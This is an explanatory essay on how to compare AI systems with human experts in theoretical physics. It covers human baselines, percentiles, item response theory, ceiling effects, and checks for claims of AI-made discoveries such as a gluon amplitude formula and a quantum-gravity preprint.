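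Pay affects how people work. *ABC-Bench* paid experts $200 for each finished task, with a maximum of five hours per task, so finishing in two hours instead of five raised their hourly pay from $40 to $100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave participants bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A speed bonus makes sense when measuring how long a job takes a skilled person, but on a theory problem it would discourage experts from checking a limiting case or trying a second approach.

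Hourly pay with a bonus for quality suits theory work better. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a senior expert inspects each piece of work and sends back anything inadequate, and revision time counts towards the total. Poor effort usually produces signs such as implausibly short working times, blank answers, or scores that fall over the day.

### Time, tools and practice

Even when people and AI systems work under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, people may be at a disadvantage because they are new to the software. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a monitor program had to approve each proposed experiment before a fixed AI coder carried it out. It rejected 5.6 human proposals per run, compared with 0.3–0.6 for the newest models, and three-quarters of the rejections were because the description was too vague. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing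 time than in the first ten, so people were evidently learning the system.

Rejections didn't use up the computing budget, and the researchers don't see them as clear evidence that the set-up held people back. Still, each human run cost $9,123 on average, so a practice session would have been cheap by comparison. The researchers did pay participants to read about the relevant field for 4–16 hours beforehand. That is a good precedent for physicists, who rarely start a project without looking at the literature.

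If a time limit is too short, many people will still be working when it runs out. None of the human runs in TasteVal reached the 120-hour limit, and the median person worked for 67 hours. When many people reach the limit, their scores depend on the limit as well as on their ability, and the evaluator should report this.

Evaluators who measure human working times may also be tempted to leave out the people who failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated task lengths from the 286 successful attempts out of about 460. If one expert solves a problem in four hours and another gives up after twelve, this method records four hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this pushes the estimates towards a lower bound on human time.

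Real theoretical work takes too long for any of these designs. Each of the 56 FrontierPhysics projects would take a physicist about 270 days, so having two physicists redo each one would take more than 80 person-years. Evaluators usually use estimates instead, as the organisers of TheoPhysEval did, even in software, where tasks are much shorter. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, only five of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more in one well-known set have measured human times.

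Time estimates can be quite inaccurate even for short tasks. The experts in *APEX-Agents* estimated the sampled tasks at 1.70 hours on average, but they took 1.37 hours, so the estimate was 24% too high. The published figure of 33% compares the measured time with the estimate for the whole benchmark. Nobody knows the typical error for a nine-month project.

For theory, it is better to test a stage that experts can complete in a few days, such as finding where two theories conflict or choosing a decisive calculation. The result then supports a claim about that stage only.

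### Whether the experts may use AI

Many physicists now work with AI, so banning it would test them under unfamiliar conditions. Some would refuse to take part, and those who remained might not be typical. But if the experts are allowed to use AI, their score partly measures the AI.

In Srivastava's baseline, for example, the participants could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent. The scores therefore compare people who had access to a model with the same model working alone. The people contributed by drawing out more of the requirements that the simulated customer had not volunteered (83%, compared with 59% for the agent). They also returned to the customer repeatedly during the work, while the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build. But the participants and the agent used different software around the model, so the difference in their scores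 doesn't isolate the human contribution.

A ban on experts using AI models has to be enforced. *ABC-Bench* took screenshots through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared the submissions with answers written by models. An expert who makes the same odd mistake as a popular model has probably consulted it, but matching correct answers don't show that.

As a compromise, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same AI coder carry out everyone's experiments, but did not let the human experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An evaluator testing theory synthesis might similarly let experts use AI for algebra and programming but not for proposing the theory. This rule would be hard to enforce, because an expert who asks an AI about an integral can easily end up discussing whether the approach makes sense.

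If the budget allows, it is best to test the experts both with and without AI. *Efficiency vs Capability* describes a study in which a coin flip decided, for each piece of work, whether a software developer could use AI. The evaluator could assign problems to theorists in the same way. If each of our 20 experts attempts four problems, two with AI and two without, the study takes 80 expert-days and each average has a margin of about ±11 points. The evaluator can then compare the system alone, the experts alone and the experts with AI. The evaluator should record the date and the name of the model with the assisted score, because that score will change as models improve.

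### What to publish

*STREAM* sets out what a report should contain about its human baseline:

- the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias, such as having drawn them all from one research group;
- their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between the human test and the AI test, such as marking people only on questions from their own field;
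- the time allowed, the resources available, how the evaluators motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any signs of poor effort.

A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. High cost is an acceptable reason if the evaluators give a rough figure. A panel of experts could, for example, decide what score would be significant, preferably before seeing any results. Comparing only with earlier models is riskier. *STREAM* warns of a ratcheting effect, in which each new model looks like a small step from the last and readers lose sight of how capable the models are in absolute terms.

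By these standards, the published account of Srivastava's baseline covers the time limit, the tools and the individual scores well. Its main section on the baseline calls the participants applied scientists but doesn't describe their experience or explain how the company found them.

Evaluators of theory work should also publish every attempt, including failures, in a table of scores by expert and problem. Other researchers could then recalculate the result for a narrower group, such as people working in their own field. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also recommends publishing the credentials and pay structure of the people who wrote the hardest questions, but not necessarily the questions themselves, because they would soon end up in training data.

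Fully disclosing the experts' qualifications can compromise their privacy in a small subfield. "A professor who has published on this technique" may describe only five people, who all know one another, and some would refuse to take part if colleagues could work out that they had failed. The evaluator can publish broad descriptions and let an independent auditor check the unpublished details.

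## Placing a model's score in a human distribution

A model's percentile is the share of human test-takers who scored below it, so a model at the 90th percentile outscored 90% of them. Percentiles are easy to understand, but a model's percentile can change a great deal when the comparison group changes, even if its answers stay the same.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states must pass to practise. OpenAI placed this score at about the 90th percentile, and that of its previous model, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th.

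OpenAI cited no source for GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-timers. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups of test-takers.

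| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February examinees | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th for the whole exam in the last row, but its text and table give 45th.)

The fourth row is calculated from the third. Out of every 100 first-timers, 62 scored below GPT-4, and about 31 of those scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 69 who passed, of whom 31 (45%) scored below GPT-4. Those who passed are the right comparison group for the claim that GPT-4 does as well as a qualified lawyer.

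According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first calculated the percentile reject Martínez's conclusion. His last two rows do assume that the scores were normally distributed, with a spread he inferred from New York's pass rate. But the fall from the 90th to the 68th percentile doesn't depend on those assumptions, because both figures come from charts that Illinois published.

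GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Essays make up half the exam, and the original graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guidelines. On the multiple-choice half, Martínez found that the score depended on the prompt. With a prompt that only asked it to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, which would put it at the 48th percentile of those who passed. With worked examples and a carefully designed prompt, it got 79.5%, the 82nd percentile.

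A gain of less than nine points in accuracy moved the model past a third of the group because most examinees score near the middle. Among first-time examinees, a 20-point gain from 280 to 300 on the whole exam raises the percentile from 41 to 64, but the same gain from 340 to 360 raises it only from 93 to 98. Equal gains in percentile therefore don't mean equal gains in performance, and evaluators should publish the score and the prompt along with the percentile.

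### Beating everyone in a small group

The bar exam has thousands of examinees, but a test of theoretical physics may have only a handful. A model that outscores everyone who took a test may be better than any expert, but the evidence for this is weaker when few people took it.

Suppose that a share $q$ of all experts would outscore the model. The chance that $n$ experts picked at random all score below it is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

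$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Experts tested, all outscored | Share of experts who might still outscore the model |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | up to 78% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

A model that outscores two experts could still be well below the expert average, because there is a 5% chance of drawing both from the weakest 22% of the field. To show with 95% confidence that it beats 99% of experts, it would have to outscore every expert in a random sample of 299. If one of 20 experts outscores the model, the upper bound on the share of all experts who would do so is about 22%, compared with 14% if none does.

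The same sample size supports a slightly stronger claim in a small field. If only 60 people in the world work on a subject and the model outscores everyone in a random sample of 20, probably at most six of the 60 could outscore it, which is 10% instead of 14%. But one person is more than 1% of a field of 60, so beating 99% of the field means beating everyone. To support that claim with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to test 57 of the 60.

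These figures assume a random sample of experts, which volunteers are not. They also treat each result as fixed, although a better expert may score below the model on a bad day. Strictly, $q$ is the chance that a randomly chosen expert, in one sitting, outscores this particular run of the model. To find out how many experts are better than the model, an evaluator has to test each expert several times or on many questions.

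Competitions avoid the sampling problem because everyone in the group takes the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for fourth place among the 255 contestants at the 2026 linguistics olympiad, and that rank needs no margin of error for sampling. Its score could still have been different on another set of problems.

### When people also reach the top

In July 2026, 666 contestants from 117 teams took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven contestants scored the full 42 points, and that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their AI models had too. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four more models and reported a score of 42 for each. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the olympiad's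 organisers graded the two Chinese entries, while AI graders marked the other four.

If all six results are right, the systems have tied with seven teenagers, and their scores can't show which system is best or whether any is better than the teenagers. One system might have barely solved the last problem, while another might have solved much harder ones. This ceiling effect also made it impossible to separate the best agents on TheoPhysEval.

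A tie at the top has no single correct percentile. About 98.9% of the contestants scored below 42, which is full marks, and 100% scored 42 or less. The International Mathematical Olympiad's official *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows full marks as 100% and the next score in its list, 38, as 98.4%. OpenAI instead reported the 85th percentile for GPT-4's top mark in Advanced Placement Biology, an American school exam, because 15% of candidates get that mark. OpenAI's convention is safer because it doesn't credit the model with beating people who did equally well.

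A single question can also have a ceiling. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) page shows that all six members of the British team got full marks on problems 1 and 4, so those problems did not separate them. On problem 3, one member scored seven points and the other five scored one or none.

The 2026 chemistry olympiad left more room above the best human score. IChO's *Protocol on the Final Results* (2026) gives the highest score on the theory paper as 56.15 out of 60, with an average of only 33.6%. A system that scored 59 would have beaten the best contestant by 2.85 points. A test for comparing AI with experts should also leave room above the best human score, by including some questions that none of the experts can answer. If the task is checkable, the test's designers then need a way to find the answers that the test-takers don't have, such as starting with a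 solution and constructing a problem from it.

### The same total from different abilities

People with the same total can also have got different questions right. Two teammates at the International Mathematical Olympiad both finished with 29 points, the lowest score that earned a gold medal. The olympiad's published table shows that one got full marks on problem 3 and none on problem 2, while the other did the reverse.

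AI systems can have much more uneven profiles than this. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Astronomy* in August 2026) tested five models on 49 theory problems and eight data analysis problems from the 2022 to 2025 astronomy olympiads. Each model had one attempt at each problem and the same sheet of constants and formulas as the students. Two people with long experience of the olympiad marked the answers separately with the official scheme, then settled their differences by discussion.

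On the theory papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 85.6% and GPT-5 84.2%, and both ranked first or second against the 200–300 students every year. Data analysis, which involves reading and drawing graphs, gave different results. These are the ranks for 2025:

| Model | Rank in theory | Rank in data analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 117 |
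| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 177 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked among the top ten in theory but below the median student in data analysis. A single overall rank would misrepresent its performance in at least one of the two.

The theory scores were also uneven. GPT-5 averaged 90% on physics and mathematics problems but 76% on problems that involve geometry, such as working out positions on the celestial sphere. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 77% and 53%. Centrum.cz describes a typical mistake. In a problem about a solar eclipse, three of the models assumed that the centres of the Sun, Moon and Earth must lie exactly on a straight line, which isn't generally true, and everything they calculated afterwards was wrong.

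The score gap between the two kinds of problem is weaker evidence than the ranks that the model differs from people. Students may also find spherical geometry harder, and ruling that out would require comparing their scores on the same problems.

Ranks don't show how far apart scores are. In the 2024 theory exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.0% and o3 scored 67.3%, but both would have come second, so one student must have outscored both models and none scored between them. Medals are even less precise, because this olympiad gives gold to anyone who scores more than 160% of the median. Claude Opus 4.1's score on the 2023 theory exam would have earned gold but placed it 45th.

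All five models date from 2025, and spatial reasoning has improved since then. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models can use the instructions to find the mistake in photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This task differs from astronomy, but the improvement is a good reason not to assume that newer models are still weak in geometry.

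### Putting questions and people on one scale

Percentiles require everyone to take the same test. Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, makes it possible to compare people who answered different questions. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

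where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Take $a=1$. A physicist whose ability equals the difficulty of a problem has a 50% chance of solving it. If her ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is three units higher, 95%. The units are called logits.

We estimate her ability as the value of $\theta$ that makes her actual answers most probable. Suppose she solves problems of difficulty −1 and 0 and fails one of difficulty 2. The best estimate is then about 1.2, the ability at which her three chances of success add up to 2, the number she solved. Three problems give only a rough estimate, but the same method works with more.

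*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, says that item response theory could put models and people on one scale even if they answered different questions, but that hardly anyone has used it for this. Such a scale would be useful in theoretical physics, where nobody can attempt every problem. Each expert could answer the problems from their own field plus a few shared problems that link the fields, and an AI system could answer all of them.

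One obstacle is the number of experts needed. If 20 experts of about the right ability attempt a problem, the 95% margin of error on its difficulty is roughly ±0.9 logits. An expert who seems to have a 50% chance of solving it may really have anything from a 29% to a 71% chance. Cutting the margin to ±0.2 logits would take nearly 400 experts.

The method also doesn't remove ceiling effects. If a system answers every question correctly, its answers become more probable the higher we set $\theta$, so the best estimate is infinite. Even when a system misses some questions, the easy ones give little information about its ability. A question it has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives less than a fifth as much information as one where the chance is 50%.

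### Questions that are harder for a model than for people

The formula assumes that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. When this assumption fails for two groups, psychologists call it differential item functioning, and a single ability score can be badly misleading.

Suppose a test has 20 algebra problems and 20 geometry problems, all of difficulty 0 for people. A physicist of ability 0 will solve about half of each kind, or 20 of the 40. A model has a 95% chance of solving each algebra problem and a 27% chance of solving each geometry problem, so it solves about 24. Its estimated ability is 0.45, which is higher than the physicist's.

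Both of them then take a second test, with five algebra problems and 35 geometry problems. The problems are equally hard for people, so the physicist again solves 20. An ability of 0.45 predicts that the model will solve 24, but the model solves about 14. The first test measured something real, but its score doesn't predict how the model will do on a different mix of questions. Likewise, a model's score on a test of calculation might not predict its score on a test of choosing between theories.

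GPT-5's astronomy results could be a mild case. It scored 92% on problems that students found hard and 77% on those of medium difficulty. Pinheiro and colleagues attribute this partly to chance, because with only 11 medium problems, a few mistakes can change the score a lot.

Differential functioning occurs even when only the language of a question changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. In a set of school mathematics problems, 48% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, with an average shift of 1.14 logits. In a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, 32% did, with an average shift of 1.50 logits. These shifts don't measure differences between models and people, but they suggest that a question's difficulty for a model can depend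 on features that the question's author would consider irrelevant.

It is usually better to keep questions that behave differently for models, and report a score for each kind of question, than to drop them. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions from American school tests and found that many words linked to differential functioning belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Removing all the geometry from our example would make the model look excellent, but the test would no longer measure geometry.

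Checking for the problem is harder with one model than with a group of people, because one model provides only one set of answers. An evaluator can estimate each question's difficulty from people's answers, estimate the model's ability, and see where its results differ from what those estimates predict. If the model was expected to solve nine of ten questions about limiting cases but solved four, it needs a separate score for limiting cases.

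### Human tests or tests made for AI

The main argument for giving AI systems human tests is that only a test that people have taken can show how a system compares with people. There is also some evidence that people and AI systems partly share what they find difficult. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues cite research in which both tended to fail on the same problems, given a good measure of difficulty, though these were simple problems such as additions and anagrams.

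The argument against comparing a model's score with human scores is that exams for people rely on what examiners already know about people. The bar exam doesn't need to test everything a lawyer does, because a graduate who can analyse a contract in an essay can probably also read a client's letter and notice that a page is missing. We can't assume that these abilities go together in a language model. Martínez adds that human candidates sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text and is in effect taking it open-book.

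Tests made for AI can check for failures that examiners of people rarely think about. For example, a test of theory synthesis could present the same problem in five notations and count how often the system changes its answer, or include a citation that doesn't exist and check whether the system relies on it. A physicist would probably get nearly everything right, but this is still worth confirming with a few people, because without human scores the results would only list the system's faults, without showing how it compares with people.

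Claims that a model has reached or passed a human level should be based on the human test, and decisions about whether to rely on the model should be based on the AI-specific test. Averaging the two scores would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want a scale that doesn't depend on whoever happened to take a test. They define the level of a question by the share $p$ of the world's population who would answer it correctly:

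$$L=-\log_B(p).$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. A problem in quantum gravity that 800 of the world's roughly 8 billion people could solve would be at level 7. Because each level is ten times as selective as the one below, the scale distinguishes between rare abilities that percentiles compress into the last fraction of a percentage point.

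Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers start with questions for which they have the success rate of some group, such as 15-year-olds in an international school survey. They give a language model the question, a description of the group and the group's success rate, and ask it to estimate the rate for the whole world. The model has to allow for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

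To check the method, language models estimated a full sample's success rate from that of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3–4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren's mathematics and science in many countries, they were off by 12–16 points.

A baseline without a language model takes the subgroup's rate as the estimate. On ICAR, this baseline had an average error of 0.068, and the models' error was lower. On TIMSS, the subgroups' own rates correlated with the full sample's at about 0.83, while the models' estimates correlated at only 0.5–0.7, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The check is also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose rate the model had to estimate, whereas most of humanity was in neither the subgroup nor the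 full sample.

Other research gives little reason to trust language models to judge what people find hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil.

Errors in the estimated success rate matter most at the high levels, where theory synthesis belongs. If the true rate is 50%, overestimating it by 0.03 moves the level only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true rate is one in ten million, an estimate of 3% is also off by about 0.03, but it puts the question at level 1.5 instead of level 7. An error that looks tiny in the validation can therefore misplace a very hard question by more than five levels.

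The base is uncertain too. Romero and colleagues used separate rubrics to sort questions into levels for each kind of demand, then estimated how quickly success falls from one level to the next. The base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume (how much material a task involves). At those values, about one person in 3,500 would reach level 5 for knowledge, but only one in 34 million would for volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so success hardly fell as the level rose. The data contained few questions at the highest levels, and most came from tests for schoolchildren or the general public, so we can't be sure from them how the scale behaves among research physicists.

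Even with perfect estimates, a high level wouldn't always mean a hard question, because rare knowledge isn't always hard to acquire. Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, an Indonesian language, and hardly anyone else knows its word for "dog". The question "What is the Kalamang for dog?" would therefore be above level 7, about as high as our quantum gravity problem, although any Kalamang-speaking child could answer it. For theory synthesis, it is safer to measure $p$ among people with the relevant training.

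### Four attempts against one

The comparison also has to give both sides the same number of attempts. With one attempt each, a physicist who solves 70% of the problems is ahead of a model that solves 50%. If attempts are independent, the model's pass@4 is about 94%, well above the physicist's single-attempt score, but she would score about 99% with four attempts.

Extra attempts are sometimes less obvious. An evaluator who tries several prompts and publishes the best result has given the model several chances, as in the bar exam, where the prompt alone made a difference of 34 percentile points. Limiting submissions doesn't fully solve this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's entry in a programming olympiad ranked ahead of all but five of 330 contestants, under the same five-hour limit and 50-submission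 cap. But the entry was an ensemble of several models working together, which can write and discard many programs for each one it submits. A fair comparison has to account for that work, so evaluators should report the total computation used as well as the number of submissions.

### One system against one person, or against ten

Comparing an ensemble of models with individual teenagers means comparing a team with individuals. On research problems, this mismatch can favour either side. Suppose a test has 50 problems, five from each of ten fields of physics. Each specialist solves 80% of the problems in her own field and 10% of the others. An AI system solves 60% in every field.

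| Test-taker | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---:|
| One specialist, all ten fields | 8.5 |
| AI system | 30 |
| Ten specialists, each in her own field | 40 |
| Twenty specialists, two per field, counting either one's success | 48 |

The system solves more than three times as many problems as any single physicist, but does worse than the specialist in all ten fields. A headline could accurately report either result alone, but together they suggest that the system has more breadth than any one physicist and less depth than a specialist. The last row is the human version of pass@k. If two specialists work independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds.

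*GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) notes that a specialist from a neighbouring field would need considerably longer than a leading expert to solve a typical TheoPhysEval problem. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 should therefore be compared with the score of a panel that has a specialist for each problem.

For theory synthesis, the members of a human panel also need to work together. On a set of separate calculations, they can work alone and the evaluator can add up their results. But an expert on gravity and an expert on quantum fields may each know half of what is needed to combine their theories without either seeing how the halves fit. They would need time to talk, and probably time to learn each other's methods. A panel of experts working separately would therefore be a weak baseline for a system trained on both literatures.

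## Judging a claim that performance has entered new territory

"New territory" can mean performance that is new for AI, better than people's, or new to science. Showing that a result is new for AI requires earlier systems' results on the same task. The physicists behind the gluon result happened to have such a result. According to the Harvard Gazette, they gave ChatGPT their unwieldy formula in the spring of 2025, and "it just fumbled". Less than a year later, a newer version simplified it. This is one problem, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving in general.

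Showing that a system outperforms people requires human scores on the same task. A single discovery can't provide those scores, because nobody set a group of experts the same problem. A claim that a result is new to science needs a different kind of evidence, which can be organised under six checks.

### Six checks

1. **Is it absent from earlier literature?** Alex Lupsasca, one of the physicists on the gluon project, once got stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars. ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes, using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s. This was useful, but the identity wasn't new. A model may know papers that everyone in the field has forgotten, so a specialist should search for the result under other names and in other notation.
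2. **Has someone independent verified it?** The checker should use a different method. In one submission to *OpenProblemBench*, a program agreed with the brute-force program meant to test it, because both contained the same mistaken convention.
3. **Is it clear what people contributed?** The account should say who chose the problem, who suggested the method and who caught the mistakes.
4. **Do the researchers disclose failed attempts?** Suppose a company tries 300 open problems and gets 300 plausible solutions, all wrong. If the reviewers miss the error in 2% of them, the company has six false breakthroughs to announce.
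5. **What could experts have done with similar effort?** The product of two random hundred-digit numbers is almost certainly absent from the literature, but only because nobody has wanted it.
6. **If it is a theory of nature, does it agree with observation?** A calculation within an accepted theory can skip this check.

### The gluon formula

A gluon can spin in either of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. For decades, physicists generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara suspected an exception when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* reports that the team worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand but couldn't simplify the complicated expressions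 they got.

ChatGPT-5.2 pro then proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons. According to NDTV, the internal OpenAI model that ran for 12 hours also produced the formula, along with the proof. The proof matters because a pattern that holds in small cases can fail in larger ones. For example, if you join every pair of points on a circle with straight lines, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

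The physicists also checked the formula in two standard ways. They confirmed that it satisfies a recursion that builds the amplitude for many gluons from amplitudes for fewer, and that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy becomes very small. These physicists were co-authors, and two of them worked for OpenAI, but any specialist can repeat the tests.

The division of work is fairly clear. People suspected the amplitude wasn't zero and calculated the small cases, and the models found the general pattern and proved it. We know about one failed attempt, but not how many other problems physicists have taken to OpenAI without success. The comparison with experts is unresolved, since Strominger couldn't say whether his group would have found the trick.

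The formula follows from an accepted theory, so it doesn't need to be tested by experiment. Testing it would also be hard, because the exception arises only for complex-valued momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions. Lupsasca calls the formula the first significant discovery in theoretical physics made by an AI, while Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, called it "journal-level research". I think Craig's description fits the evidence better.

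### Nine loops

Anthropic's nine-loop calculation, announced in September 2026, is easier to compare with earlier work, because progress can be measured by the number of loops. Lance Dixon and a colleague had published the eight-loop version in 2023.

Specialists can also test such an answer without repeating the calculation. For example, when two of the particles fly off in nearly the same direction, the six-particle amplitude must reduce to a simpler one that physicists already know. An answer with a wrong term would usually fail such a test. Dixon has his own techniques for validating the result, so he would be a much better judge than a second model.

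Claude apparently relied on known methods, so much of the human contribution lies in the papers that developed them, and the comparison with experts is the most important check. Physicists had reached eight loops and might have reached nine with more time and computing. To show that Claude went beyond them, Anthropic would need to compare the computing it used, including failed runs, with a specialist's estimate of what people would have needed. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence only of a long and accurate calculation.

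### Putting the weak force on a grid

Physicists often calculate the effects of the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice. This works less well for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Particles that behave this way are called chiral fermions, and putting them on a lattice tends to spoil a symmetry the theory needs. In 1998 Martin Lüscher solved the problem for the simplest kind of force. Craig's October 2026 preprint, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, extends the method to some harder cases, including the Standard Model of particle physics.

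Craig, who by then had a one-year visiting position at OpenAI, describes the division of work unusually well. He proposed the strategy, which went through several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts before they reached a proof that Astra led. He then rewrote much of Astra's text. He and his colleagues also proposed tests of the method, and Astra ran them.

He had apparently never published on lattice theory. AI let him work outside his field, but it made him less likely to notice a subtle mistake, so an independent check by a lattice specialist matters more here than it did for the gluon formula.

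The result is new, but that is weak evidence about what experts could have done, because only about three papers in the previous 25 years had tried to extend Lüscher's method in this direction. One can object that most specialists left the approach because it seemed unpromising, and that AI has now taken it a little further. The preprint is a long way from a complete definition of the theory on a lattice, and it doesn't seem to make practical calculations of the weak force possible.

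### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

Chandrasekaran's November 2026 preprint is the only one of the four that proposes to combine two theories. The usual approach to quantum gravity treats gravity as ripples on a fixed spacetime. It works at low energies, but more precise calculations give infinities that physicists can't remove by adjusting a few measured constants. Chandrasekaran tries to avoid choosing a fixed spacetime.

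1. He takes a region called a causal diamond, which lies between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one.
2. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the region's boundary before any quantum theory comes in. What remains is the independent information, mainly the gravitational waves crossing the boundary and the area and orientation of the corner where the two cones of light meet.
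3. He turns this information into quantum quantities by the standard rule for doing so.
4. He builds larger regions by joining diamonds and summing over the possible states on the boundaries they share. Xataka compares this to tiling a bathroom.

He also defines a clock by how far light travels along the boundary before it reaches the corner. Gravitational waves focus the light, so it has to travel further to reach a corner of the same area. A limit on the clock therefore limits the waves, and he argues that this leaves only finitely many possible states. The number of states stays infinite in the two-dimensional toy model he treats first, which has no gravitational waves.

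He claims that the theory gives finite amplitudes, that area comes in discrete amounts, and that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its area in natural units, as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s. He also claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies.

### Where the finite answer comes from

His main example of a finite amplitude is the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the quanta of gravity. Let $s$ be the corner's area divided by $4G\hbar$, where $G$ is the strength of gravity and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant. The answer is a sum over wavelengths, which get shorter as $k$ increases:

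$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-2ik/s}}{k^2}.$$

The exponential always has size 1, so the sizes of the terms fall as $1/k^2$ and the sum is finite. The conventional method expands in powers of $G$ before summing. Since $1/s$ is proportional to $G$, this means replacing the exponential by $1-2ik/s$ and so on. The second term then contributes

$$-\frac{i}{s^3}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k},$$

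which is infinite. The sum of $1/k$ is about 14.4 after a million terms and 28.2 after a trillion, and it never stops growing. The expansion goes wrong because $2k/s$ isn't small when $k$ is as large as $s$, however weak gravity is.

This mathematics is correct, and it shows how an expansion can create an infinity that the full answer doesn't have. But the infinity that made earlier theories fail is a different one, which appears when physicists calculate precisely how two gravitons scatter off each other. The sum above follows only one polarisation and one angular pattern on a single boundary, and its exponential comes from a phase that Chandrasekaran chose for the second step of the process. So the example suggests that the infinity in graviton scattering might also be an artefact of the expansion, but doesn't show that it is.

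He also gives a general argument that the sums over intermediate states converge. Suppose the state arriving at a boundary has components $a_j$, and the state it has to match has components $b_j$. If each has a total probability of 1, then

$$\sum_j|a_jb_j|\le 1.$$

This inequality holds in every quantum theory whose evolution preserves total probability. The difficult part is showing that quantum gravity has such states and such an evolution, with the symmetries of general relativity intact. A critique summarised in an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.com makes much the same point. The critic says the preprint takes independence from the choice of coordinates as an axiom, without proving that a consistent theory satisfies all the axioms. The critic also says nothing shows that this way of solving the classical equations fixes the quantum theory uniquely.

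### What the preprint leaves unproved

The argument for finitely many states needs at least one state to exist in the region, since a region with no allowed states would also have finitely many. Chandrasekaran argues that such a state exists at every order of approximation. For the full theory, he gives what he calls "strong evidence", and he describes one step as a heuristic in a footnote. He also leaves for later whether a different starting state would give an equivalent theory.

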